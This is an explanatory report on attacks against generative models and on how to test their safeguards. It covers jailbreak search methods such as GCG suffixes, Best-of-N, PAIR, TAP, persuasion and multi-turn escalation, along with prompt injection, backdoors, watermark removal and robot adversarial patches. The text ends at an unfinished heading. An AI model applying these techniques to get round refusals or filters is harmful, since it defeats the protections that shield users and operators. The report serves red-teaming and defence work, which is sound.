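# Attacks on Generative Models: What Attackers Want from Language, Image, Video and Robot Models, and How to Test for It

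## How the five kinds of model work and where an attacker can reach them

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from many examples and then produces new material of the same kind, which may be text, pictures, video or robot movements. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit a model's learned, statistical behaviour rather than the servers and passwords around it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks on generative systems by what the attacker wants: forbidden output, a system that serves the attacker's purpose, restricted information, or an outage.

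The possible attacks depend on the kind of model. This report covers five kinds: language models (including those that accept images), image diffusion models, video diffusion models, consistency models, and the vision-language-action models that drive robots. These models share some parts, and an attack on a shared part in one kind of model often works on another with small changes.

### Language models and vision-language models

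A large language model (LLM) reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a vast amount of raw internet text. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives and rarely declines a request.

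LLMs learn to refuse requests in later training. In the pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues describe, developers fine-tune the base model on a small set of ideal replies, train a second model to predict which of two replies people prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to train the LLM to give replies that the second model scores highly. If the preferred answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, the tokens that open a refusal become more probable. What the base model learned from the internet largely stays in the weights (the numbers that training sets). Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, which an attacker tries to make less probable.

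Another weakness is that the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, retrieved web pages and tool results all end up in the same row of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. They compare it to SQL injection, in which a database runs commands that someone typed into a form.

A vision-language model (VLM) adds an image encoder to an LLM. The encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A small adapter then projects those vectors into the space that the LLM uses for its tokens, and the LLM processes them together with the text. An attacker can change a pixel's value by a tiny amount, which is impossible with a word, so methods that work by many small adjustments apply directly to images.

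An LLM's inputs are text and perhaps pictures. Its intermediate states are the vectors inside the network and the probabilities it assigns. Its output is text, which in an agent (an LLM that operates software) may also be a command that another program executes.

### Diffusion models for images and video

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version on which most later work builds. Training takes a clean image x₀, picks a random step t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in random noise n:

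xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, about 0.6% of the original image's amplitude remains at step 1,000. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts the noise n, and the training loss is the squared difference between n and the prediction. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts part of that prediction, adds a little fresh noise and lowers t by one. This repeats until a picture remains.

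That model generated pictures without a prompt. A text-to-image system adds a text encoder, which turns the prompt into an embedding (again a set of vectors). The denoiser takes this embedding as an extra input at every step, so each round of noise removal brings the picture closer to what the prompt describes. Most large systems also run the process on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and expand it at the end.

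The intermediate states are the text embedding and the series of partly denoised latents. Someone with the weights can also reach the starting noise. *HOIDiNi* (2025), a method for animating people who handle objects, optimises the starting noise by passing gradients back through all the denoising steps. Its purpose is harmless, but an attacker could use the same calculation to search for noise that produces a chosen picture, without changing the prompt.

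Video diffusion models apply the same process to a block of frames, denoising them together so that they are consistent with one another. *VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three main approaches. AnimateDiff freezes the layers of an existing image model and inserts new layers that handle motion. Mira and CogVideoX train one large network on space and time together. InstructVideo fine-tunes an already trained video model, using reward models to push it towards more appealing pictures and a closer match to the prompt. A generator built like AnimateDiff keeps the original model's image layers, so it plausibly inherits their weaknesses. Defenders also have more to check in video than in still images, because a sequence can carry a meaning that no single frame has.

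### Consistency models

A thousand passes through a large network is slow. Even with faster samplers, diffusion typically needs 10 to 2,000 times the compute of a one-step generator, according to Song, Dhariwal and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Models*. Their alternative rests on the fact that the noisy path can be made deterministic: an equation called the probability flow ODE links each noise sample to exactly one clean image. A consistency model learns a function f that maps any point on such a path straight to its clean end. Two points on one path must therefore give the same answer:

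f(xₜ, t) = f(xₛ, s)

f must return its input unchanged at the clean end. Without this requirement, the network could satisfy the equation by outputting the same grey square for every input.

Most developers distil such a model from a finished diffusion model, called the teacher. They add noise to a training image, have the teacher take one small step back along the path, and train the new model, the student, to give the same output for the images before and after that step. Song and colleagues also showed how to train one without a teacher. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, their distilled model scored 3.55 with one pass and 2.93 with two, while Ho and colleagues' earlier diffusion model needed 1,000 passes to score 3.17.

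For prompted generation, the function also takes the condition c as an input, written f(c, xₜ, t) in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The class overlaps with the others. For example, *VideoScene* (2025) distils a video diffusion model into a one-step generator of 3D scenes, and Jiang and Zou (2026), in *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, built a four-step student of the image generator Stable Diffusion from a 50-step version of the teacher's process.

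Wang and Kantarcioglu (2024) point out in *How to Backdoor Consistency Models?* that one defence against hidden triggers in diffusion models looks for a telltale shift between one denoising step and the next. A consistency model goes straight to the finished image, so this defence has no intermediate step to examine. The shorter chain should also let an attacker who holds the weights obtain gradients with less computation, although this is inferred from the design and not measured in any of these papers.

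### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the red block" into robot movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, divide it into three parts. An image encoder and a language backbone work much as in a VLM, and many models also feed in the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. The third part, the action decoder, comes in several designs:

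- Token decoders cut each movement into numbered bins and generate the bins one after another, as an LLM generates words. OpenVLA, the usual target in published attack studies, works this way.
- Regression decoders output the continuous numbers for a movement in a single pass. Some designs replace this single pass with a small diffusion model over actions.
- Flow-matching decoders start from random noise and follow a learned direction of travel to a movement, in fewer steps than standard diffusion. The robot model π₀ is an example.

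Developers train most VLA models to imitate recorded demonstrations, so flaws in the recordings carry over into the policy (the rule that maps observations to actions). The backbone also has the weaknesses of LLMs, including susceptibility to planted instructions.

Many of these models predict a chunk of future actions from one observation, and the robot carries out the whole chunk before the next camera reading. Li and colleagues call this interval a visual blind spot. A robot that performs 20 actions a second in chunks of 20 acts on old information for a full second. An attack can also persist each time the robot takes a new camera image. A printed patch on the table appears in every image, so it keeps affecting the policy for as long as it lies there.

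### The safeguards around a model

Developers place protections at several points, and an assessor needs to know which of them a given test included.

- An input filter checks the prompt and any uploaded image before generation.
- Refusal training changes the weights of a language model, as described above.
- Concept removal changes the weights of an image or video generator so that it no longer draws a banned subject when asked.
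- An output filter checks the finished text, picture or video before the user receives it.
- Physical limits cap a robot's speed, force or reach, or stop it altogether, whatever the model commands.

The service that runs a model applies the filters, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training and concept removal change the weights, so their effects remain in a downloaded copy, but anyone with that copy can train it further to remove them.

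OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a system with several layers of safeguards. A language model first checks the request and may refuse it, then a separate monitor checks the generator's inputs and the finished image. OpenAI tested the full system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For one of the two models in the release, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user a forbidden image. For sexual content, 10.4% led to a harmless image, 89.1% were blocked, and 0.52% would have shown a forbidden image. The blocking layers provided most of the protection in that category, so a test of the generator alone would have missed it. The prompts were also a fixed set, so we can infer little from the results about an attacker who adjusts after each failure.

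Video needs more checks. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, it applied classifiers to prompts, frames, audio transcripts and scene descriptions, according to its *Sora 2* safety page. It also closed some inputs entirely, and its *Sora 2 System Card* lists restrictions on all video uploads and on images of photorealistic people. Robots have little time for checks. Li and colleagues warn that the delay from a safety check can make a correct decision arrive too late to matter.

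### What the attacker knows

White-box access means the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its weights, its architecture and, in the strict definition of Vassilev and colleagues, its training data and any defences. Black-box access means the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but knows little or nothing else. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

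Access varies within each of these labels. Some black-box services return only text, while others also return token probabilities or let the user adjust them, which gives an attacker much more to work with. A good threat model specifies the attacker's access. In Wang and colleagues' threat model for video, for example, the attacker submits prompts and receives videos but cannot see the parameters, architecture or training data, and does not know the captions used in training.

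Knowing how a model works does not give an attacker control over it. An attacker may know every weight of an open model but be able to influence someone else's copy only through a web page it reads. White-box tests are useful even for closed products because they estimate what the best-informed attacker could do.

### How an attacker searches for a working input

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often small, computed to alter a model's behaviour. Researchers usually limit its size, most commonly by capping the change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm). Other limits cap the Euclidean distance between the original and altered inputs (L2) or the number of values changed (L0).

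Take an image filter that blocks any picture with a score above 2.5, and a picture of three pixels with brightness 120, 60 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The filter computes

score = 0.02 × 120 − 0.03 × 60 + 0.01 × 200 = 2.6

and blocks the picture. The attacker may move each pixel by at most 4 levels. Lowering the first and third and raising the second gives 116, 64 and 196, and the score becomes 2.32 − 1.92 + 1.96 = 2.36. The picture passes, and no viewer would notice the change. Real images make this easier, since a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values to nudge, and many tiny effects add up.

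Papers state such limits on different scales. A limit of 8/255 means 8 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only 4 if they run from −1 to 1, the range that Ho and colleagues used.

**Gradient search** needs white-box access. The gradient shows how fast, and in which direction, the score changes as each input value changes. In the example, it is the three weights. The Fast Gradient Sign Method moves every pixel once, by the full allowance, in the direction that helps the attacker, as in the example. Projected Gradient Descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any pixel that has passed the limit back within it. Text tokens are discrete, so the program uses the gradient to pick promising token swaps and then tries them. For a robot, the attacker averages over many camera angles and lighting conditions so that a printed pattern still works when the arm moves.

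**Query-only search** does not need the weights. If the filter returns its score, the attacker can raise one pixel by one level, see the score rise by 0.02, and recover that pixel's weight. Four queries, one for the original picture and one per pixel, reveal the whole toy filter. If the filter returns only "blocked" or "allowed", the attacker can try small changes along the border between the two verdicts and keep the ones that help. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but that figure is for classifiers. A generator returns a paragraph or a picture, so the attacker first needs a way to score it, often by using a second model as a judge.

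**Transfer** combines the two. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, runs gradient search on it, and sends the result to the target. Models that learned the same task often have similar decision boundaries, which helps the perturbation work on the target, though success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. Because open-weight models are easy to obtain, attackers can use gradient methods against closed products too.

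Poisoned training data can reach all five classes, through behaviour hidden during training. The other points of contact differ by class:

| Model class | A user can send | A third party can plant | The weights also expose | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model or VLM | Prompts, conversation, images | Web pages, documents, tool results | Internal vectors; gradients to tokens and pixels | Text, commands to other software |
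| Image diffusion | Prompts, images to edit | Text or images that the user passes on | Text embedding, starting noise, every half-cleaned latent | Image |
| Video diffusion | Prompts; images or clips if the service allows them | Text, images or clips that the user passes on | The same, plus the layers that handle motion | Frames, sometimes sound |
| Consistency model | Prompt or other condition | Text or images that the user passes on | Starting noise; few or no intermediate images | Image, video or 3D scene |
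| VLA model | Spoken or written instruction | Objects, patches and text in camera view | Image vectors, gradients to pixels, planned action chunk | Physical movement |

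## Stating what the attacker wants before testing

A tester should choose what to measure at each of these points of contact based on what the attacker wants. The tester therefore has to settle the attacker's goal first, and then state what the attacker can do, what the attacker knows and what would count as success.

### Four goals and four capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues define four goals for attacks on generative systems:

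- Misuse enablement: the attacker gets round technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use, such as refusal training or a system prompt that bans certain output.
- Integrity violation: the attacker makes the system perform against its intended purpose and produce output that serves the attacker.
- Privacy compromise: the attacker gains unauthorised access to restricted or proprietary information. This covers training data, weights and architecture, and also material that the model can read while it works, such as a company's document store.
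- Availability breakdown: the attacker disrupts other people's timely and consistent access to the system.

The last three come from traditional computer security. Misuse enablement was added for generative AI. The user is usually the attacker in misuse enablement but often the victim in the other three.

An attack technique can serve several goals. An instruction planted in a web page can stop an assistant from using its search tool, make it recommend a fraudulent product, or make it forward private email. A tester who knows only that the attack is "prompt injection" therefore doesn't know what to look for.

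Vassilev and colleagues also list four capabilities. Training data control means inserting or changing some of a model's training examples. Query access means sending inputs and receiving outputs. Resource control means changing documents, web pages or other material that the model will read at run time (for a robot, a sticker on the table is comparable). Model control means changing the weights, through a fine-tuning service or in a downloaded copy. Attackers with the same goal can use quite different methods depending on their capabilities. For example, someone who wants forbidden output may search for a jailbreak with query access alone, or use model control to train the model to stop refusing.

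A test report should name the edition of the NIST taxonomy it follows, because NIST plans to update the taxonomy annually and has noted an error in the March 2025 edition. The error is on page x, which holds part of the index of attacks.

### Writing a threat statement that a test can settle

"Check the assistant for prompt injection" is not something a system can pass or fail. A testable statement names the goal, the capability, the attacker's knowledge and a success test that an outsider could apply. Here is one for an assistant that reads a user's email:

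> A stranger can send the user one email. The stranger knows which product the user has, but not its weights or system prompt, and wants a document from the user's mailbox. The tester puts a unique code in that document, and the attack succeeds if the code reaches a web address the stranger controls while the assistant is summarising the day's mail.

The attacker's goal is privacy compromise, their capability is resource control, and their knowledge is close to black-box. The attack succeeds if the code arrives, so nobody has to judge whether a reply "seems compromised". The statement should also include the number of attempts, because a stranger who can send a thousand emails and see which ones work is a much stronger attacker than one who can send only one.

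The success test often has to specify who gave the instruction. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same instruction to delete a file is ordinary cleanup when the user wants it and an attack when an outside document supplies it. A test that counts every deletion as a successful attack overstates the danger, and a filter tuned to that test will block legitimate work.

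### Making the statement exact with a security game

Cryptographers turn statements like this into a game with fixed rules. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, do the same for AI systems. A set of flags fixes what the attacker may do, and the game then runs as follows:

1. A referee trains the model. With the flag inject_learn, the attacker may alter the training data.
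2. The attacker receives the weights (see_model), the ability to query the model (black_box), both or neither.
3. The attacker chooses a prompt and, with inject_infer, the context around it, such as retrieved documents.
4. The model produces a result, and a yes-or-no rule φ decides whether the prompt, context and result together are acceptable.
5. The attacker wins if the answer is no, unless the win is trivial. Someone who trained the model to believe that elephants fly, and then asks whether elephants fly, has shown nothing.

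These flags correspond closely to training data control, resource control and query access. No flag lets the attacker edit weights directly, so the game covers model control only when the attacker gains it through fine-tuning data.

The attacker's advantage is

advantage = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the system behaves acceptably when nobody attacks it. Suppose an image generator draws something banned in 2% of ordinary runs and 30% of attacked runs. The advantage is 0.28, since the attack gets no credit for failures that would have happened anyway. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) follows similar logic. It tests each hazardous request in its original form and again after an attack technique has transformed it, and looks for a decline in safety between the two.

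Privacy tests may need a different baseline. In one game that Villa and colleagues describe, the referee tosses a coin to decide which of two records goes into the training data, and the attacker must work out which one. Random guessing is right half the time, so an attack with 55% accuracy is weak, although a jailbreak that worked 55% of the time would be alarming.

Real tests fall short of this ideal in two ways. Villa and colleagues say that nobody can implement φ, so a tester has to substitute a person, a classifier or a simple rule, whose mistakes affect the measured success rate. The search is also incomplete. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a map of prompt injection techniques, defines the attacker's aim as the highest success probability over all texts of a given length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ texts of 50 tokens. A tester can try only a tiny fraction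 of them, so a measured success rate is at best a lower limit on what the strongest attacker could achieve.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and as a result they test for the wrong thing. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the terms most clearly. They use "jailbreak" for a goal and a target, where the attacker wants content that the model's safety training taught it to refuse. They use "prompt injection" for a mechanism, where the attacker's text overrides an application's or user's instructions because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from other input.

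Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, but each can happen without the other. A customer who makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor has injected a prompt without bypassing the model's safety training. Someone who gets forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt has jailbroken it, but this isn't prompt injection because there was no instruction to override.

Other papers distinguish jailbreaks from injections differently. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) classifies attacks by who gives the instructions. Jailbreaks and direct injections both come from an authenticated user, whereas indirect injections come from someone with no authority over the system. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) uses the terms for successive steps of one attack. Injection puts the attacker's text into the model's context, and a jailbreak then gets the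 model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Vassilev and colleagues are not entirely consistent, because their glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user, but they also list jailbreaking among the techniques for planted instructions.

The most practical convention is to reserve "jailbreak" for input from the user and "indirect prompt injection" for text that a third party plants. The remedies differ because an operator can ban an abusive user but usually has no control over the author of a web page. If planted text also defeats safety training, the tester can record that separately.

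### Rival ways of sorting attacks

Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, which divide the field in incompatible ways. Each way is useful for some purpose, but most are poor starting points for a test.

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) classify attacks by target and technique. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers on LLM security, and arranged them in a taxonomy with 507 end points, or leaves. Of these, 401 have at least one published attack; the team added the other 106 by reasoning about possible threats. They then placed each leaf in a grid of six techniques and four targets: safety bypass, hijacking of systems and tools, theft of information, and disruption of service.

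The first two targets are safety bypass, where an attack succeeds through harmful output, and hijacking, where it needs the model to take an action. Testers can therefore check for a safety bypass by reading the reply and for hijacking by inspecting the log of actions. This distinction is little help with robots, because everything a robot model outputs is an action.

The grid also separates an attack from the search method that found it. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose token swaps, produces odd strings of tokens. Iyer and colleagues classify it by those strings as a safety bypass through obfuscation. They found 29 names for GCG in the papers they reviewed, so counting attack names would badly overstate the variety of attacks.

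Their checks also give a reason to start with the attacker's goal, which seems easier to agree on than the technique. When a second language model re-sorted 200 of the attacks, its sorting matched the original on the target in 94.5% of cases but on the exact cell in only 80.5%. Most of the disagreement was about technique.

Li and colleagues classify attacks on VLA models, and defences against them, by whether they happen during training or use. This helps a developer decide where to intervene. For example, a developer can check the training data for poisoned demonstrations and monitor the robot while it works to catch attacks that use a printed patch. However, classifying attacks by timing doesn't show what the attacker gains. A test for a hidden trigger also has to cover both stages, because the trigger enters during training and does its damage later.

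For agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey with the same short title as the injection map, list seven goals:

- G1: stealing data
- G2: subverting integrity or bypassing safety rules
- G3: gaining privileges
- G4: wasting resources
- G5: fraud
- G6: establishing a lasting foothold
- G7: compromising the supply chain

Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat G3, G6 and G7 as enablers, which give an attacker more leverage, and G1, G4 and G5 as outcomes, which do the harm. G2 can be either. This scheme is the best of these for multi-step attacks because it stops a tester from reporting an intermediate step as the final damage.

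*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) groups attacks into four families: integrity, safety, control and poisoning. The families are convenient for finding related papers. However, the first three describe what goes wrong and poisoning describes when the attack happens, and one paper ended up in two families. Privacy and availability have no family of their own.

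A broad category may suit a company estimating its losses, but it gives a tester little idea of which test to run. For example, Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, puts jailbreaks, prompt injection and deepfakes together under "Misuse", which covers 81 of the study's 133 incidents. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, separate 19 objectives from 40 techniques. They assign each technique to one objective, though they warn that a technique often supports several.

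### What changes when a method moves to another kind of model

An attack rarely works unchanged on a different class of model. Up to four parts need replacing: the input the attacker controls, the objective the search optimises, the search method and the success test.

Jain and colleagues write the objective of a targeted attack in a standard form. The program looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

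L(F(X + δ), Y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here X is the original input, F is the model, Y is the output the attacker wants, L measures how far the actual output is from Y, and ε limits the size of the change. An untargeted attack instead maximises the distance between the actual output and the correct one. A jailbreak maximises the probability that the output contains forbidden content. An attacker can therefore often pursue a new goal on the same model by changing only the objective.

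Adapting an attack to a different kind of model takes more work. Suppose a method alters the pixels of an uploaded photograph so that a VLM writes a chosen sentence, and an attacker wants to use it against a robot that runs OpenVLA. The input becomes a printed patch in the camera's view, and the limit on each pixel's change becomes a limit on the patch's size. The search for a patch must average over viewpoints and lighting. The target sentence becomes a sequence of discretized movements, which is a small change because OpenVLA generates movements as tokens. A flow-matching model such as π₀ has no token probabilities, so the objective has to measure the distance between continuous movements instead. One wrong movement may do no harm if the robot looks again and corrects itself, so the tester should count failed tasks or unsafe movements over the whole run.

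Image diffusion models need a different objective because they have no next word to make more probable. The program can instead search for a prompt that lowers the denoiser's error in predicting noise, measured on a picture of the subject the attacker wants. That error varies with the noise and the denoising step, so the program has to average it over many noise samples and steps. A low error doesn't guarantee that the finished picture shows the subject, so a person or classifier still has to check. With a consistency model, the program can score the finished picture after a single pass. With video, the tester has to judge the whole clip.

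Even two language models can differ enough that an attack that works on one fails on the other. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes work on diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a reply in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Jailbreaks built for ordinary LLMs transferred poorly to these models, but attacks designed for parallel generation had high success rates. Many ordinary jailbreak searches try to force an agreeable opening to the reply, which plausibly matters less when the model doesn't write the opening first. An unadapted attack may fail only because it doesn't suit the model, so its failure is poor evidence that the model is safe.

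### Which combinations researchers have studied

The table shows the four goals for each model class. The language model row gives leaf counts from Iyer and colleagues, whose four targets match the NIST goals only roughly. The VLM row gives the number of papers in Jain and colleagues' survey. The other rows are rougher judgements of how much published work exists.

| Model class | Misuse enablement | Integrity violation | Privacy compromise | Availability breakdown |
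|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Well studied (377 leaves) | Well studied (68) | Some work (35) | Thin (27) |
| VLM | Well studied (21 papers) | Well studied (20 on integrity, 14 on control) | Thin | Thin |
| Image diffusion | Well studied | Some work, much of it on hidden triggers | Well studied | Protective perturbations well studied; slowdowns thin |
| Video diffusion | Some work | Thin | Thin | Thin |
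| Consistency model | Thin | Thin | Thin | Thin |
| VLA model | Some work | Well studied | Thin | Some work, on freezing the robot |

Most of the VLM attacks that Jain and colleagues surveyed use images. Of the 65 works they tabulated, 58 attack through images or video, and only 4 specifically target video. Their attack categories leave out privacy and availability, so the survey is weak evidence about how much work exists on either.

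Models can still be vulnerable to attacks in a cell with few tests. Iyer and colleagues cite a published attack that made a model produce 46 times as many tokens as normal. None of the six benchmarks they audited covers that category of attack.

### Four cases that are hard to classify

Awkward cases are easier to resolve if the assessor asks what the attacker ends up with, which system failed, and which steps were only a means to that result.

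A user might jailbreak a chatbot to make it recite a novel from its training data. The goal is privacy compromise, because the user wants proprietary text that the model memorized. The jailbreak is what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call an enabler. The success test should therefore compare the output with the book. A model that agrees to recite chapter one and then makes up the text has broken its rules but leaked nothing. Extraction succeeds whenever the model recites the real chapter, even without a jailbreak.

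When an email makes an assistant send the user's files to a stranger, the attack is both an integrity violation, because the assistant acts against its user, and a privacy compromise, because the stranger gets private files. Vassilev and colleagues call a similar case a blend of the two. If the stranger wanted the files, the privacy compromise is the main goal and hijacking the assistant is the means. Such cases are easy to classify inconsistently. Iyer and colleagues' grid has no leaf for information theft through indirect injection, yet in their audit they credit two benchmarks with testing that combination.

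Watermark removal fits the four goals badly. A watermark here is a signal in a generated picture or text that lets a detector recognise where it came from. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify its removal as an attack from data to data, because the attacker edits a finished file and needn't touch the model. In their formalisation, the attacker starts from a marked file x̃ and looks for an edit U that maximises

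Pr[V(U(x̃)) = 1] subject to S(U(x̃), x) ≥ τ and C(U) ≤ B

V equals 1 when the detector fails to detect the mark. S measures how similar the result is to the unmarked original x, and τ is the lowest acceptable similarity. C measures the resources the edit uses, and B is the limit on C. Without the similarity condition, an attacker could succeed by painting the whole picture black.

Removing a watermark makes the detector give a wrong answer, so it is best classified as an integrity violation against the detector. The generator produced a permitted picture and marked it as intended, the attacker learned nothing secret, and nobody lost service. An owner who regards the mark as a technical restriction on use could argue for misuse enablement instead. Huwyler lists watermark removal with model theft as a threat to intellectual property, which suits a company protecting its ownership but not a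 newspaper trying to recognise generated photographs. Vassilev and colleagues discuss watermarks only as a defence, and report that no technique is robust in all circumstances. A threat statement should name the detector as the target and specify whether the attacker can query it.

Some artists add adversarial perturbations to their pictures before publishing them, so that a model that trains on or edits the pictures works badly. Technically, the artist is the attacker, and has training data control if a developer collects the pictures. The artist's goal is availability breakdown if they want to make the model useless for that work, and integrity violation if they want to teach it a false association. Vassilev and colleagues note that tools made for artists could do harm if used maliciously. The classification would stay the same, because it depends on the effect on the model and not on who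 is in the right. A developer who strips out the perturbations is attacking the artist's protection. The test for this is similar to the one for watermark removal, since the protection has to stop working while the picture stays recognisably the same.

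## Testing whether a language model's refusals hold

In a test of refusals, the attacker is a user who tries to get the model to enable misuse. In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two reasons refusal training can fail.

They called one of them competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. For example, if a prompt demands a strict format with no room for an apology, the model can't refuse without disobeying an instruction.

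The other, mismatched generalization, arises because a model learns to read from an enormous range of languages, codes and formats but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand a harmful request written in a form it never learned to refuse. Developers can narrow this gap by adding examples of the missing forms to the training set. A conflict between aims is harder to remove, because a useful model still has to follow instructions.

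### How attackers search for a jailbreak

Gradient search over a suffix, which Andy Zou and colleagues published as GCG in 2023, adds a block of tokens s after the request x. The program looks for the block that minimises

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, s, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here y is an agreeable opening the attacker chose in advance, and p is the probability the model assigns to it. Once a reply has begun by agreeing, the most plausible continuation is often the answer. In each round, the program uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, tries a random sample of them on the model and keeps the best. Summing the loss over many requests produces a suffix that can work on most of them, and summing it over several open models makes the suffix more likely to work on a closed one. A low loss means only that the opening is likely, so the tester still has to read the rest of the reply.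 The suffixes are usually gibberish, so a filter for improbable text can catch them.

Best-of-N needs neither gradients nor much skill. A program alters the request at random, for example by changing capitals or scrambling letters, and resends it until a reply contains what the attacker wants. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

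1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 63%. Measured success usually rises more slowly, because some requests are much harder than others and keep failing after the easy ones have succeeded. John Hughes and colleagues, who published the method in December 2024, got GPT-4o to comply with 89% of their requests, using up to 10,000 tries on each. GPT-4o is long out of date, but an attacker who keeps trying can still have a high chance of success even when each attempt rarely works.

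In attacker-model search, a second language model writes the prompts. In PAIR, this model repeatedly reads the target's latest refusal and rewrites the request. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), it writes several versions of each prompt, drops those that scored badly and builds on the rest.

Persuasion attacks change the apparent reason for a request. Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP) does this in a single message, using techniques such as appealing to authority or posing a hypothetical. An attacker can also work over several turns, starting with a harmless request, then asking for a little more each time and building on the model's own answers. A filter that checks each message separately may flag none of them.

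Attackers exploit mismatched generalization when they disguise a request by encoding it, translating it or breaking it into pieces that the model must reassemble. The model must still be able to read the result, which limits how elaborate the disguise can be. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, combined 67 techniques into composite attacks but allowed only one encoding or similar transformation in each. Chains of transformations tended to produce prompts that the models couldn't parse.

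### When the model accepts images

Gradient search is easier on a picture than on text, because pixel values can change in tiny steps. With v as the picture and δ as the perturbation, the objective becomes

minimise −log p(y | x, v + δ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Many papers keep ε small so that nobody notices the change to the image. A jailbreaker uploads their own picture, so the change needs to be hidden only if a filter or another person inspects the upload. Otherwise, a tester who applies a limit such as 8/255 may understate the danger.

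Jain and colleagues trace part of the weakness to image encoders, which developers often pretrain on pictures alone and which inherit the weaknesses of ordinary image classifiers. They also describe attacks on the space where a model combines words and pictures. The attacker searches for a harmless-looking input whose vectors are close to those of a forbidden concept. If a VLM uses a publicly available encoder, an attacker may be able to run this search without the language model's weights.

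Here too, an attacker can disguise a request without using gradients. One way is to draw the request as text in a picture, which the model may read without applying what it learned about refusing typed requests. Best-of-N then varies the font, colour and position of the words. Another way is to split the request between a picture of an object and a text question that would be harmless about most objects. Separate filters for text and pictures can both pass such a request, so the developer needs to check the two together.

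The image test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses forbidden requests that combine text and pictures. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is relevant to attacks that split a request between text and image, but it provides little evidence about attacks that optimise an image's pixels.

### When the language model generates by diffusion

A masked diffusion language model starts with a reply made of blanks, called mask tokens, and fills them in over several rounds. It can use the text on both sides of a blank to fill it. *MaskForge* (2026) lists LLaDA, Dream-7B and the multimodal MMaDA among the research models, and Mercury and Gemini Diffusion among the commercial ones.

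Diffusion language models don't write the start of a reply first, so attackers supply parts of the reply instead of forcing an agreeable opening. The DIJA attack, from *The Devil behind the mask* (2025), alternates fixed text with blanks that the model must fill to fit their surroundings. An ordinary LLM that has started to comply can still switch to a refusal at the next token. In DIJA, the fixed text after a blank makes a refusal fit poorly, and the model fills many blanks in parallel, which leaves less opportunity to stop it partway. PAD, from *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), also exploits parallel generation by applying pressure at several points in the reply. It worked against models that were current at the time, including LLaDA and MMaDA.

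An attacker can get the fixed text by jailbreaking an ordinary LLM. The method in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) does this, then blanks out evenly spaced parts of the LLM's answer and has a diffusion model fill them in. Success is harder to judge because the attacker already has much of the answer, so the tester should count only harmful content that the diffusion model added.

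*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a defence and tests it against DIJA and PAD, and against ordinary jailbreak prompts, which often transfer poorly to diffusion models. The attacks that use blanks work only if the service accepts mask tokens or a partly written reply, so a tester should check whether the product allows either.

### What adaptive attacks achieved in 2026

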